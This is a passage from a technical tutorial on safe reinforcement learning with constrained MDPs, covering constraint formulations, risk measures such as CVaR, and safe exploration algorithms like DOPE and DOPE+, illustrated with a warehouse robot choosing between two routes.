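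Another way to remove the oscillation is to give the policy a small bonus for randomness, measured by its entropy. Every λ then has a unique best policy, which changes smoothly with λ. If the robot receives τ times the entropy of its choice at the junction, its best policy is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−0.9(1−λ)/τ)).

At τ = 0.1, λ = 1.146 gives p = 0.211, so the algorithm can converge there. A smaller τ distorts the problem less but makes the policy more sensitive to λ. The bonus also gives every available action a nonzero probability, so the designer has to remove from the model any action that must never occur.

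Lu and colleagues combine an entropy bonus with a small penalty on large multipliers. They prove that the final policy comes within a constant times ε of the best reward and of every limit, after a number of gradient evaluations that grows, up to logarithmic factors, as follows:

- 1/ε² if the algorithm solves the policy problem accurately before every multiplier update.
- 1/ε^3.5 if it makes one policy update per multiplier update, after a careful start.
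- 1/ε⁵ if it does the same without the careful start.

Reducing the error tenfold takes about 100 times as much work with the first version and about 3,200 times as much with the second. Many earlier guarantees required every state to have a positive starting probability, but Lu and colleagues remove that requirement. Their guarantee still allows a small constraint violation, so meeting a strict limit requires a safety margin.

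Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead keep the switching in the deployed system. They add λ to the state and train one policy to respond well to every value of λ. In operation, the system keeps updating λ from what happens. The multiplier records how far the system has fallen behind on a requirement, and the policy switches when the shortfall becomes large.

They prove that the long-run averages meet the requirements with probability 1, and that the expected reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B bounds how far a single step can deviate from a requirement. This guarantee applies to individual runs, not just to an average over runs, which is valuable for safety. However, it holds only if the update continues for as long as the system operates, and long-run averages allow temporary violations.

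In a simulation, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. But the agent had no other task, so the experiment did not test how much reward the method gives up.

### Boundary-seeking policy gradient

Fan and colleagues' method uses their theorem about the limit to guide learning without a separate multiplier update. It calculates the gradients of reward and cost, then moves the policy along the part of the reward gradient that leaves cost unchanged for small steps. It also moves the policy along the cost gradient in proportion to b minus the current cost, so cost falls when it is above the limit and rises when it is below.

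If the gradients are exact, the step sizes are suitable and the cost gradient never vanishes, the cost converges to b from either side. If the policy also converges, no small change along the boundary can improve its reward to first order. The policy may still be suboptimal, because reward can have several local optima in the space of policies.

Raising the cost to b is a mistake when the best policy is already safe. Suppose the reward in the corridor falls from 2 to 0.5. The robot should then always take the long route, which has a reward of 0.474 and no cost. The boundary-seeking update would still push p to 0.211, which lowers the reward to 0.424 and exposes the workers to the robot. The implied multiplier is −0.5, so the method rewards harm instead of penalizing it. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the multiplier need not be valid unless the final policy is locally optimal among all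 safe policies. A designer should therefore check that the task conflicts with the limit before using the method.

Fan and colleagues tested the boundary-seeking method on one task, SafetyPointGoal1-v0, in which a simulated robot navigates to goals. They compared it with CRPO, which switches between improving reward and reducing cost, and ESPO, which combines the two gradients according to how far they conflict. The boundary-seeking method earned the most reward and kept its cost near the limit, while the other two kept theirs well below it. The results were reported as curves, without a table of final scores, and the comparison did not include a primal-dual method.

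They also scored each method by the absolute difference between its cost and the limit. This score rates a policy five units over the limit the same as one five units under it, so it measures how closely a method matches the limit, not how safe it is.

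## Which safety requirements can be written as limits on visit frequencies?

A limit on expected discounted cost is linear in the occupancy measure x, and the basic program relies on this. Many safety requirements have a different form. For example, a hospital may want a robot never to enter an operating theatre, and an insurer may care more about the worst runs than the average. A limit on x can express a requirement only if policies with the same x either all meet it or all break it. The program stays linear only if the requirement can be written as linear inequalities in x.

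*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven kinds of constraint and separately mentions variance limits and logical rules. The table sorts the main kinds, along with tail-risk and convex limits, by what a designer must do to express them.

| Requirement | Example | How to express it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on expected discounted cost | On average, one corridor visit per run | One linear inequality in x |
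| Ban on a state or action | Never exceed the torque limit | Set x(s,a) = 0 |
| Limit on expected cost at each step | At most a 1% chance of overheating at any step | Linear, with a separate table for each step |
| Limit on the chance of ever failing | At most a 5% chance of a crash | Add a failure state and count without discounting |
| Limit on the harm in every run | Never more than two passages | Add the accumulated cost to the state |
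| Limit on the worst runs | Average harm in the worst 10% of runs | Add the accumulated cost and search over a threshold |
| Rule about order or repetition | Enter only after clearance | Add a memory to the state, sometimes with yes-or-no variables |
| Even coverage, or closeness to a reference | Spread visits across all roads | Use a convex program |

### Bans and limits at each step

x(s) sums the probabilities of being in s at each step, weighted by γ^t. These weights are positive, so x(s) = 0 exactly when the probability of being in s is zero at every step. Setting x(s) = 0 therefore bans the state completely, even with discounting. Setting x(s,a) = 0 bans a single action in a single state. To keep a cost below a threshold at every step, such as a torque limit for a robot arm, we can ban every state–action pair whose cost exceeds the threshold. It is best to delete the variables for banned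 pairs from the program, because the solver satisfies constraints only to within a margin of error.

A ban applies to accidents as well as to deliberate choices. Suppose the floor at the junction is slippery and sends the robot into the corridor 1% of the time, whichever route it chooses. Then x(H) is positive under every policy, so a ban on the corridor makes the program infeasible. The owner has to fix the floor or accept a small probability of entry.

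Banning an action at every step makes the problem smaller when the model is finite and known. Kushwaha and colleagues describe constraints that must hold at every step as significantly harder than limits on accumulated cost, which is true when a system still has to learn which actions are dangerous.

The discounted table adds all steps together, so it cannot express a limit on the expected cost at a particular step. Runs of fixed length have a separate table for each step, which can express such a limit and let it vary from step to step. Wachi and colleagues mention the example of a speed limit that changes during a drive.

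### The chance of ever failing

To limit the probability of a crash, the designer adds a "crashed" state that the agent cannot leave and limits the expected number of entries into it. A run can include at most one entry, so the expected number of entries is the probability of a crash.

With discounting, however, a crash at step t adds only γ^t to the sum. Kushwaha and colleagues first describe the discounted sum as "essentially" the discounted probability of failure, but then treat it as the failure probability itself. At γ = 0.9, a robot that is certain to crash at step 50 has a discounted sum of about 0.005, so it would meet a 1% limit on the probability of failure.

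The discounted sum is an exact probability if runs really do stop with probability 1−γ after every step. Suppose each passage through the corridor has a 5% chance of ending in a crash. The robot then crashes before its run stops with probability

0.0405p/(0.19 + 0.0405p).

A robot that always picks short crashes in 17.6% of runs. Limiting crashes to 5% of runs allows it to pick short with probability p up to 0.247. If the robot ran forever, it would be certain to crash eventually for any fixed p above zero.

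For tasks that end by themselves, such as a single delivery, the designer can drop the discount factor and count expected visits before the end. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020), in *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, give the flow equations for this case, which are the usual ones without γ. With two end states, "delivered" and "crashed", the probability of a crash is the flow into "crashed":

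Σ x(s,a)P(crashed|s,a) ≤ δ.

This is linear in x, but it requires runs to have a finite expected length. The problem remains a single linear program only if the reward is also undiscounted.

A cruder method is to limit the expected number of visits to unsafe states, which is never smaller than the chance of at least one visit. Wachi and colleagues describe this limit as a cautious substitute for a limit on that chance. It can be far too cautious when visits cluster. If an agent has a 1% chance of getting stuck in an unsafe state for 100 steps and otherwise avoids unsafe states, its expected number of visits is one, which bounds the chance of a visit only at 100%.

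Discounting weakens this method as well. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) shows that an averaged or discounted condition is necessary but not sufficient for staying safe throughout a run, and that a tighter limit can guarantee safety up to a chosen step. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitable limit on cumulative cost can imply a limit on the probability of leaving the safe set, but the two limits are not equivalent.

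Each unsafe step up to step T adds at least (1−γ)γ^T to the discounted share of unsafe time, so a limit of b = δ(1−γ)γ^T keeps the chance of any unsafe step up to T at or below δ. For δ = 0.05, T = 50 and γ = 0.9, this gives b = 0.000026. The robot could then take the short route on only about 0.005% of trips, although 0.2% would meet the 5% requirement.

### The same frequencies with different risks

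A robot that draws "short" with probability 0.211 at every junction has the same x as one that draws once at the start, as the comparison of one coin toss with many showed. Their risks differ even more over an endless run.

| | Draw at every junction | Draw once at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ever entering the corridor | 1 | 0.211 |
| Expected total discounted cost | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the total | 0.63 | 1.93 |
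| Total cost if the robot enters | Varies | 4.74 |

If a single entry would contaminate a sterile area, the second robot is safer, even though the first is better at limiting repeated exposure. Since x is the same for both robots, any function of x has the same value for both. The chance of ever entering and the variance of the total cost are therefore not functions of x in this model.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) makes a similar comparison with an agent that earns one unit of reward and takes one unit of damage each time it goes left. Going right ends the episode. If total damage may never exceed 5, the best policy is to go left five times and then right. If only the expected total damage is limited to 5, going left with probability 5/6 at each step is optimal.

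In this example, both policies earn 5 on average and have the same expected number of moves in each direction. But under the random policy, the agent takes more than 5 units of damage in about a third of episodes and none in a sixth.

### Harm that comes late

A robot that enters a hazard at step 50 and stays there for good has a total discounted cost of

0.9^50/(1 − 0.9) = 0.05.

One passage through the corridor at step 1 counts as 0.9, about 17 times as much. With an allowance of B = 1, the robot could stay in the hazard permanently from step 22.

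Raising γ reduces the problem. At γ = 0.99, the robot that stays in the hazard from step 50 has a total cost of 60.5. But a higher γ also gives more weight to late rewards, which the owner may not want. Wachi and colleagues define separate discount factors for reward and cost, so γ could be 0.9 for reward and 0.99 for cost.

But each discount factor has its own occupancy measure, and both measures must come from the same policy. This requirement can make the problem non-convex. For example, suppose a robot waits at a door and leaves with probability u at each step. The expected number of steps it spends at the door is 1/u without discounting and 1/(0.1 + 0.9u) when steps are discounted with γ = 0.9.

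| Policy | Undiscounted steps | Discounted steps |
|---|---|---|
| Leave at once, u = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave with u = 0.1 | 10 | 5.26 |
| Average of the two rows | 5.5 | 3.13 |
| Leave with u = 0.182 | 5.5 | 3.79 |

No stationary policy achieves the averaged pair of values, but a robot can achieve it by picking one of the two policies at random at the start and following it throughout. With two measures, policies with memory can therefore achieve combinations of values that stationary policies cannot. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) identifies the same loss of convexity when one policy has to work in two possible environments.

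For runs of fixed length, the separate tables avoid this difficulty because the program stays linear whatever weights reward and cost have at each step.

### Adding the accumulated cost to the state

To limit the harm in every run, the designer can include the harm done so far in the state. If the robot may use the corridor at most once per run, its state needs a counter that is 0 before the first passage and 1 afterwards. Banning the action short when the counter is 1 enforces the rule. This at most doubles the number of states, and the program is still linear.

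The best policy takes the short route on the first trip and the long route on every later one. Its total discounted reward is 5.64, compared with 5.74 for the best policy under the expected limit B = 1. In this example, guaranteeing the limit on every run lowers the reward by less than 2%.

A cap on the total discounted cost needs a finer record. Let z be the remaining allowance, measured from the current step. After a step with cost c, it becomes (z − c)/γ, and the robot may only take actions that leave it able to keep z from going below zero. Starting from z = 1, the robot can take the short route on trips 1, 12 and 22. This costs 0.9994 in every run and earns almost exactly the reward of the best random policy. (The cap still discounts late harm, so it does not solve the problem of the robot that settles in a hazard.)

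Grontas and colleagues note that methods based on tables are effectively intractable because z can take a continuous range of values. A designer can divide z into levels and always round it down, which keeps the limit valid but leaves some of the allowance unused. With 100 levels, the warehouse robot's program grows from 500,000 unknowns to 50 million.

The same record can express a limit on the probability of a bad run. If at most 5% of runs may include more than two passages, the third passage counts as a failure, and the methods for limiting the probability of failure apply.

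### Limits on the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst share β of outcomes. For a random cost Z it equals

CVaR(Z) = min over t of t + E[max(Z − t, 0)]/β.

The best threshold t separates the worst outcomes from the rest. With β = 0.1 and Z equal to the total discounted cost of a run, the robot that draws once has a CVaR of 4.74, because more than 10% of its runs have that cost. For the robot that draws at every junction, the mean and standard deviation imply a CVaR of at most 2.88. A limit of 3 therefore rules out only the first robot.

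Applying such a limit requires adding the accumulated cost to the state. For a fixed threshold t, the program counts only the part of each new cost that takes the total above t. The expected sum of these excess costs is linear in the occupancy measure over the enlarged state space, so the designer can solve a linear program for each candidate t and compare the results.

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, avoid the larger state by applying the risk measure to individual steps. They treat x as the probability distribution of a single step's reward, or equivalently its cost. The CVaR limit then becomes

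min over t of Σ x(s,a)[t + max(c(s,a) − t, 0)/β] ≤ b.

CVaR can distinguish different intensities of harm. Two robots have the same average speed near people if one moves at 0.5 metres per second for 10% of the time and the other at 1 metre per second for 5%. With β = 0.05, their CVaRs are 0.5 and 1.

The corridor cost is always 0 or 1, so its per-step CVaR is x(H)/β as long as this is below 1. A limit on the per-step CVaR is therefore a rescaled limit on x(H). The per-step CVaR is also the same for both coin-tossing robots. These robots are a counterexample to Lee and colleagues' claim that two policies with the same occupation measure must be identical.

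Optimized certainty equivalents are a broader family of risk measures that replace max(Z − t, 0)/β with another suitable function of Z − t. For any fixed t, each step has an ordinary reward or cost, and Lee and colleagues show that the duality gap is zero under Slater's condition. If this condition also holds throughout a suitable range around the best t, their method, which optimises over t and the multipliers together, solves the original constrained problem exactly. The method can update the policy with standard learning algorithms such as PPO.

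This family requires a search over t because each t gives a convex set of acceptable tables, but the union of these sets may not be convex. In a finite model with one per-step CVaR limit, the best t is always one of the cost values. With ten distinct costs, a designer can solve ten linear programs and keep the best result.

### Rules about order and repetition

Some rules depend on what has already happened. For example, the robot may be allowed to enter the corridor only after a worker has cleared it. Adding one bit to the state to record the clearance turns this rule into a ban on entering while the corridor is uncleared. This at most doubles the number of states and keeps the program linear.

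Linear temporal logic is a formal language for more general rules, such as "eventually reach A and stay there" or "visit A infinitely often". Software can translate a formula into an automaton, a machine whose current mode records the relevant part of the history. The designer then pairs each MDP state with each automaton mode.

Kalagarla and colleagues use this construction to maximise discounted reward among policies that satisfy a formula with probability 1. Discounted frequencies cannot express "infinitely often", because the distant future has almost no weight. Their method instead proceeds as follows:

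1. It marks the transitions that must occur infinitely often for the formula to hold.
2. It adds an artificial goal state and gives each marked transition a small chance of leading there. The goal is then certain to be reached exactly when the formula holds with probability 1.
3. It uses an undiscounted occupancy measure x to require that certainty, and a discounted measure y to calculate the reward.
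4. It adds a yes-or-no variable for each state–action pair. At most one action per state can have a "yes", and all other actions must have zero frequency in both x and y.

The last step makes the two measures share one policy. Without it, the program would have to require that x(s,a)/x(s) equal y(s,a)/y(s), which is not a linear condition. With it, the problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program, which can take far longer to solve than an ordinary linear program of the same size.

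Restricting the search to deterministic policies can also reduce the reward. Suppose the two-route robot must visit the safe road infinitely often, perhaps because its charger is there. If the automaton has only one mode, the only deterministic policy that satisfies the rule always picks long, and it earns an average reward of 0.474. A policy that picks short with probability 0.99 also satisfies the rule with probability 1, and it earns 0.943.

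This example has no best random policy, because raising p towards 1 keeps increasing the reward, but at p = 1 the robot never reaches the charger. The rule also places no limit on the time between visits. An owner who needs the robot to charge every ten trips can add a counter of trips since the last charge to the state.

### Convex functions of x

Other requirements depend only on x but are not linear in it. If the objective is a concave function f(x) and each limit has the form g(x) ≤ 0 with g convex, the problem is a convex CMDP. Such limits include:

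- A minimum entropy, −Σ x(s,a) log x(s,a) ≥ h, which makes the agent spread its time over many states and actions. (Grontas and colleagues print this example without the minus sign, which reverses its meaning and makes the region non-convex.)
- A maximum distance from a reference occupancy measure, for example that of an expert. The same kind of limit can compare a new policy with a base policy as protection against a flawed reward.
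- A maximum on the sum of squared differences between the time spent on each street and the average over all streets, so that no street gets most of the noise.

Whether two policies count as close depends on how distance is measured. Suppose two policies each spend 1% of their time in each of 100 cells, with no cells in common. The Euclidean distance between their visit-frequency tables is 0.14, but the sum of the absolute differences is 2, the largest possible value. *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Ying, Guo and colleagues, 2022) used a Euclidean limit of 0.2 in a navigation test on a 200 × 200 grid. The agent chose the high-reward route closer to a demonstration, but a limit of 0.2 would not always exclude a completely different route.

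The variance of the per-step cost under x is Σ x(s,a)c(s,a)² − (Σ x(s,a)c(s,a))². This is concave in x, so the set of x that satisfies an upper limit on it may not be convex. If the designer fixes a target m in advance, the average squared deviation from m, Σ x(s,a)(c(s,a) − m)², is linear in x. Neither expression measures the variance of a whole run's total cost.

Much of the linear theory still holds. The occupancy polytope doesn't change, the formula for recovering a policy from x still works, and every local optimum in x is global. Ying and colleagues prove that the duality gap is also zero under Slater's condition. Multipliers still describe how the best value changes when a limit changes slightly.

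The results about corners do not hold here. Maximising entropy gives the two-route robot p = 0.5 even without a safety limit, so the number of limits no longer bounds the number of states with random choices. Milosevic and Scherf note that dynamic programming no longer applies either, because there is no fixed reward for each state and action.

An algorithm can still use the gradient of f as a temporary reward. For entropy, this reward is −log x(s,a) − 1, so rarely visited state-action pairs get a higher reward. At p = 0.211, it is 1.30 in the corridor and −0.02 on the safe road. The exploration objective therefore favours moving towards the hazard, and only the cost limit restrains the robot.

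### A policy-gradient method for convex limits

Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, developed a method called PGP for maximising entropy under a convex limit g(x) ≤ 0. It minimises

−entropy(x) + β max(g(x), 0)²,

where β is now the weight of the penalty. In each round, the method runs the current policy, estimates x from the visits and calculates temporary rewards from the gradients of the entropy and the constraint. It then makes one ordinary policy-gradient update.

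Wolf and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, the final policy's entropy is within ε of the best safe value and its violation is at most ε, both in expectation. The guarantee covers finite MDPs and requires only that some policy satisfies the limit, even if none satisfies it with a margin. However, their result that the policy class can approximate every stationary policy assumes that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state, which is not true for the robot at the junction. They also tested the method on two continuous control tasks, which the theory does not cover.

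Earlier guarantees were weaker because they covered only the average over rounds, so rounds below the limit could cancel out rounds above it. In Ying and colleagues' primal-dual method, the average optimality gap and average constraint violation shrink as T^(−1/3) over T rounds, so reducing the error bound tenfold takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. A version with a tighter limit brings the average violation to zero but still allows this cancellation.

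*Double Duality* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also states its guarantee for a mixture of the policies from training, so the single policy drawn from that mixture for a run may still violate the limit.

PGP's final policy avoids this problem, but its quadratic penalty barely discourages small violations of the limit. For the robot with b = 0.1, entropy rises at the limit by about 2.8 per unit of extra corridor time. The penalty rises at the same rate when the violation is roughly 1.4/β, so reducing the violation to 0.001 requires a β of about 1,400.

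## How can a safe policy be learned when the dynamics are unknown?

The linear program needs the transition probabilities P as input. A robot in an unfamiliar building has to estimate them by moving around, and the most informative moves may break the safety limit. Most methods that stay safe while learning start from a policy already known to be safe, and depart from it only as far as the data give enough evidence that doing so is safe.

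Suppose the two-route robot works in runs of T = 10 steps without discounting, which gives five trips per run. The corridor is now dangerous only when workers are in it, which happens on 30% of passages, but the robot doesn't know this figure. A passage costs 1 if workers are present and 0 otherwise, and the expected cost per run must not exceed B = 1. If the robot picks the short route with probability p, its expected cost is 1.5p and its expected reward is 5(1+p). The best safe policy therefore has p = 2/3 and an expected reward of 8.33.

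### Regret and violation

Regret is the total expected reward that a learner gives up, compared with always following the best safe policy π*. Over K runs with policies π_1, …, π_K, it is

Σ_k [J_r(π*) − J_r(π_k)].

A robot that always takes the long route loses 3.33 per run, so its regret after 1,000 runs is 3,333 and keeps growing at the same rate. If regret grows only as √K, where K is the number of runs, then 100 times as many runs lead to 10 times the regret, and the average loss per run falls to a tenth.

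Constraint violations are commonly added up in two ways, which *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) contrasts. In the sum of J_c(π_k) − B, cautious runs cancel dangerous ones. The sum of max{0, J_c(π_k) − B} prevents this by counting only the runs whose cost exceeds B.

Suppose the robot repeats a cycle of three runs, in which it always chooses short in the first two and always chooses long in the third. Its costs are 1.5, 1.5 and 0, so its excesses over the limit of 1 are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which sum to zero. Its average reward is 8.33, so its regret is also zero. Yet the robot exceeds the limit in two runs out of three, and the sum of only the positive excesses rises by 1 in every cycle. Primal-dual updates can produce this kind of alternation.

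If the owner cares only about average exposure over many runs, it is harmless for runs below the limit B to offset runs above it. Otherwise, the requirement should be zero violation, meaning that every policy the robot uses while learning has an expected cost of at most B. Even then, a single run can exceed B by chance.

### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about cost

DOPE, the method of Bura and colleagues, achieves zero violation with high probability. It needs a safe baseline policy whose expected cost B₀ is below B. The difference d = B − B₀ is the baseline's margin. Once the method has enough data, it repeats the following steps before and during each run. (Bura and colleagues minimise an objective cost, so their reward bonus has the opposite sign.)

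1. **Estimate P.** Let N(s,a) be the number of times the robot has taken a in s, and N(s,a,s′) the number of those times that led to s′. The estimate is P̂(s′|s,a) = N(s,a,s′)/N(s,a), with separate counts for each step of the run.
2. **Build confidence sets.** For n states, m actions and a permitted failure probability set by δ, let ℓ = log(2nmTK/δ). The true probability should lie within β(s,a,s′) = √(4P̂(1−P̂)ℓ/N) + 14ℓ/(3N) of the estimate. Similar intervals of half-width e(s,a) cover the unknown rewards and costs.
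3. **Overstate the cost.** Replace the estimated cost ĉ with ĉ + e + Tβ̄, where β̄(s,a) is the sum of β(s,a,s′) over next states.
4. **Overstate the reward.** Replace the estimated reward r̂ with r̂ + (T/d)(3e + Tβ̄).
5. **Solve the program.** Find the policy, and the transition model within the confidence set, that together give the most overstated reward while keeping the overstated cost within B.
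6. **Act.** Follow the policy for one run, update the counts and start again.

The robot example shows why the cost needs a penalty. Suppose the robot estimates that workers are present on 30% of passages, give or take 10 percentage points, and knows everything else. Without a penalty, the program uses the most favorable model, 20%, and calculates that always taking the short route costs exactly 1, when the true cost is 1.5.

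DOPE's penalty covers the largest error that the choice of model can cause. The chosen model and the true one can each differ from the estimate by β, so the chosen model assigns at most β̄ of probability to the wrong next states. Each wrong next state can change the cost of the rest of the run by at most T. The expected cost under the true model therefore cannot exceed the overstated cost under the chosen one.

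This bound can be very loose. In the example, β̄ = 0.2, so each use of the short route incurs a penalty of 2, and the robot may take that route on only 9% of trips. But a wrong guess about the workers changes the cost by only 1, rather than 10, so a penalty of 0.2 would be enough and would allow the robot to take the short route on 50% of trips.

The intervals are also wide. With K = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the robot has to take the short route about 3,100 times at one step of the run to bring β down to 0.1. An ordinary 95% interval would then be about a sixth as wide. DOPE's intervals are wider because they have to hold for all states, actions and runs at once.

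The reward bonus compensates for the pessimism. Suppose the penalty raises the apparent cost of the best safe policy to B + z. Mixing its occupancy measure with the baseline's, with a weight of about z/d on the baseline, brings the cost back to B. This mixture loses at most Tz/d of reward, so a bonus of T/d times the penalty is enough to offset the loss. Yu and colleagues use such a mixture in their proof. A baseline whose cost is close to the limit has a small d, which requires a large bonus and slows learning.

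### Why the robot needs a safe start

Before the first run, the robot has no evidence that any particular policy is safe, so it cannot guarantee zero violation without outside knowledge. The baseline supplies that knowledge. It does not have to perform the task well, but the robot needs the baseline's cost or an upper bound on it.

Even with a baseline, the program is infeasible at first, because the penalties also apply to the baseline's actions and, with little data, push its apparent cost above B. DOPE therefore follows the baseline for an initial period. Bura and colleagues prove that the baseline's apparent cost falls below B after a number of runs of order T⁴n²m/d², up to logarithmic factors. The program is feasible from then on.

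The baseline may never try the actions that matter. If the robot's baseline always takes the long route, the robot learns nothing about the corridor in the initial period. In DOPE's formula, an untried action has β = 14ℓ/3 for each next state. With four states (the junction, the road, and the corridor with and without workers) and the settings above, the penalty is about 3,500. The robot could then take the short route less than once in 3,500 runs on average, even though the total cost of a run is at most 10. The robot would learn much more from a baseline that sometimes uses the corridor.

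### The extended linear program

Choosing the model together with the policy seems to destroy linearity. The flow equations contain the product P(s′|s,a)x(s,a), and both factors are now unknown. The remedy is to treat the product itself as the unknown. For step t of the run, let

x_t(s,a,s′) = the probability of being in s, taking a and moving to s′.

Summing over s′ recovers the usual x_t(s,a). The flow equations then only have to match what leaves each state with what arrived from the step before:

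Σ_{a,s′} x_t(s,a,s′) = Σ_{s′,a} x_{t−1}(s′,a,s).

At the first step, the left side must equal the starting distribution. The confidence set becomes a pair of inequalities for every s, a and s′:

(P̂ − β) Σ_y x_t(s,a,y) ≤ x_t(s,a,s′) ≤ (P̂ + β) Σ_y x_t(s,a,y).

P̂ and β are fixed during each solve, so these constraints are linear in x. For example, if the robot is at the junction and takes the short route with probability 0.5, the probability of moving into an occupied corridor must lie between 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

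The solution determines both a transition model and a policy. Dividing x_t(s,a,s′) by x_t(s,a) gives the chosen transition probability, and dividing x_t(s,a) by its sum over actions gives the policy.

The program is much larger than the one for a known model. With 100 states, four actions and 50 steps, it has 2 million unknowns instead of 20,000, plus 4 million interval constraints. The published algorithm solves a new version before every run.

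### A smaller penalty

DOPE+, the method of Yu and colleagues, follows the same steps with a different penalty. DOPE allows for the possibility that, at every step, a wrong next state changes the later cost by T. Changes this large cannot keep happening, because the cost of a whole run is at most T. Yu and colleagues measure the variance of the later cost across possible next states and show that the expected sum of these variances over a run is at most 2T², whereas bounding each one separately gives T³. This saves a factor of √T.

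With probability at least 1 − 14δ, DOPE+ has zero violation. With probability at least 1 − 16δ, its regret is at most of order

(T/d) × [T^1.5 n√(mK) + T⁴n³m/d],

up to logarithmic factors. Here T is the number of steps per run, n the number of states, m the number of actions, K the number of runs and d the baseline's margin. Only the term with √K grows as learning continues. At δ = 0.01 the safety guarantee is just 86%, but a smaller δ is cheap because it enters the other formulas only through a logarithm.

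Yu and colleagues compare DOPE+ with five earlier methods, three of which are in the table below. OptCMDP is optimistic throughout and has no cost penalty. OptPess-LP has a cost penalty and a reward bonus but doesn't choose the model optimistically.

| Method | Regret grows as | Violation without cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | T²n√(mK) | Same order as the regret |
| OptPess-LP | T³n^1.5√(mK)/d | Zero |
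| DOPE | T³n√(mK)/d | Zero |
| DOPE+ | T^2.5n√(mK)/d | Zero |

No algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T^1.5√(nmK), even without a safety limit. When d is a fixed fraction of T, the regret bound of DOPE+ matches this lower bound in its dependence on T but is larger by a factor of √n.

The improvement applies to long runs. Yu and colleagues give the main coefficient of DOPE's penalty as 2T, after a correction that keeps the penalty from rising as data accumulate. Their own coefficient is 8√T, which is smaller only when T, the number of steps in a run, exceeds 16. Bura and colleagues' formula for DOPE has T instead of 2T, which raises the break-even point to at least 64 steps.

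### What the bounds imply for 100 states

This example uses a problem with 100 states, four actions, 50 steps per run and a margin of d = 5. No policy can lose more than 50 units of reward per run, so a regret bound over K runs is informative only if it is below 50K. The figures below ignore constants and logarithms, most of which would make them larger.

| | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Lower bound, with no safety limit | 20,000 |
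| DOPE+, initial baseline period | 200 million |
| DOPE, initial baseline period | 10 billion |
| DOPE+, before the full regret bound says anything | 1 trillion |

At one minute per run, 200 million runs take about 380 years. The trillion comes from the part of the bound that doesn't grow with K and is left out of the usual summary. DOPE's proof has a similar part, of order n⁴T⁹m/d², which is far larger.

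These are upper bounds, so the methods may learn much faster in practice, and a designer cannot use the bounds to schedule training for a problem of this size. They are more useful for showing what slows safe learning. Halving the margin quadruples the baseline period, and in DOPE+, doubling the length of a run multiplies that period by eight.

### The experiments

Bura and colleagues tested DOPE on three small simulations, with 20 random runs of each algorithm:

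- In a three-state circle, an agent could move on or stay put, and staying had a safety cost. Each run had six steps.
- A wireless base station had to keep a video buffer of up to 20 packets from running empty while using its fast service at most five times per ten steps on average.
- A shop with room for six items had to maximise a week's revenue within a limit on purchase and storage costs.

DOPE never exceeded the limit in expectation, while OptCMDP exceeded it in all three. OptPess-LP was also safe, but it stayed with the baseline for so long that its regret kept rising almost linearly. In the shop, DOPE had more regret than OptCMDP because it stayed safe while learning.

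Bura and colleagues obtained favourable baselines by solving the same problem with the limit cut to 10% or 20% of the original, which requires the true model. Less cautious baselines reduced regret slightly. Bura and colleagues warn that the guarantee does not cover individual runs, so a power system, for instance, could still enter a state that trips its breakers.

Yu and colleagues compared DOPE+ with DOPE on a three-state problem with 30 steps per run, a cost limit of 18 and a baseline cost of 15. Over 200,000 runs, averaged across five random seeds, both had zero violation and DOPE+ had less regret. However, the regret plots leave out the initial period, when each method followed the baseline until its program became feasible.

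The simulation also provides little evidence about the algorithm as the theorem states it. One term in the theorem's penalty is about 4 × 10¹⁰ divided by the number of visits. With that term, no policy could satisfy the program until after more than 60 billion runs. The simulation very probably used smaller constants, for which the proof of safety does not hold, although none appear in the published list of settings.

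### When an adversary chooses the rewards

The methods above assume that each action's average reward stays the same. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, allow an adversary to choose new rewards before every run, which covers any change of priorities, hostile or not. The transition probabilities stay fixed, and the costs vary randomly around fixed averages. The learner sees rewards and costs only for the actions it takes, and regret measures its performance against the best single safe policy in hindsight.

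Their starting point is S-OPS, an earlier algorithm that stays safe by mixing. Suppose the policy it wants to try has an expected cost of at most W, which is above B. Before the run, S-OPS picks the baseline with probability

(W − B)/(W − B₀)

and the new policy otherwise, and follows that choice for the whole run. The expected cost is then at most B. W never exceeds T, so the robot with B = 1, B₀ = 0 and W = 10 can try a completely unknown policy in one run out of ten. This is far more often than under DOPE's uncapped penalty.

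A small margin slows S-OPS. If the baseline has B₀ = 0.99, the robot can try the unknown policy in only about one run in 900. Zuo and Stradi prove that S-OPS has regret of order √K/d, which improves on an earlier bound of √K/d² when the margin d is below 1. These rates omit the dependence on problem size.

A better baseline may exist that the learner doesn't know about. Let ρ be the largest margin that any policy achieves. Zuo and Stradi's new algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2 while staying safe, which takes on the order of 1/(dρ) runs. It then uses this policy as the baseline for S-OPS. Its regret is of order

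√K/ρ + 1/(dρ).

With d = 0.01, ρ = 1 and a million runs, this comes to 1,100, compared with 100,000 for √K/d. Zuo and Stradi also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm that is always safe can improve on this dependence on K, d and ρ by more than logarithmic factors. A poor starting policy therefore causes an unavoidable but one-time loss.

The size of the problem still matters. For the example with 100 states, the full bound for S-OPS is uninformative until after about 100 billion runs, because it counts each state at each step separately.

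### Several objectives and zero violation

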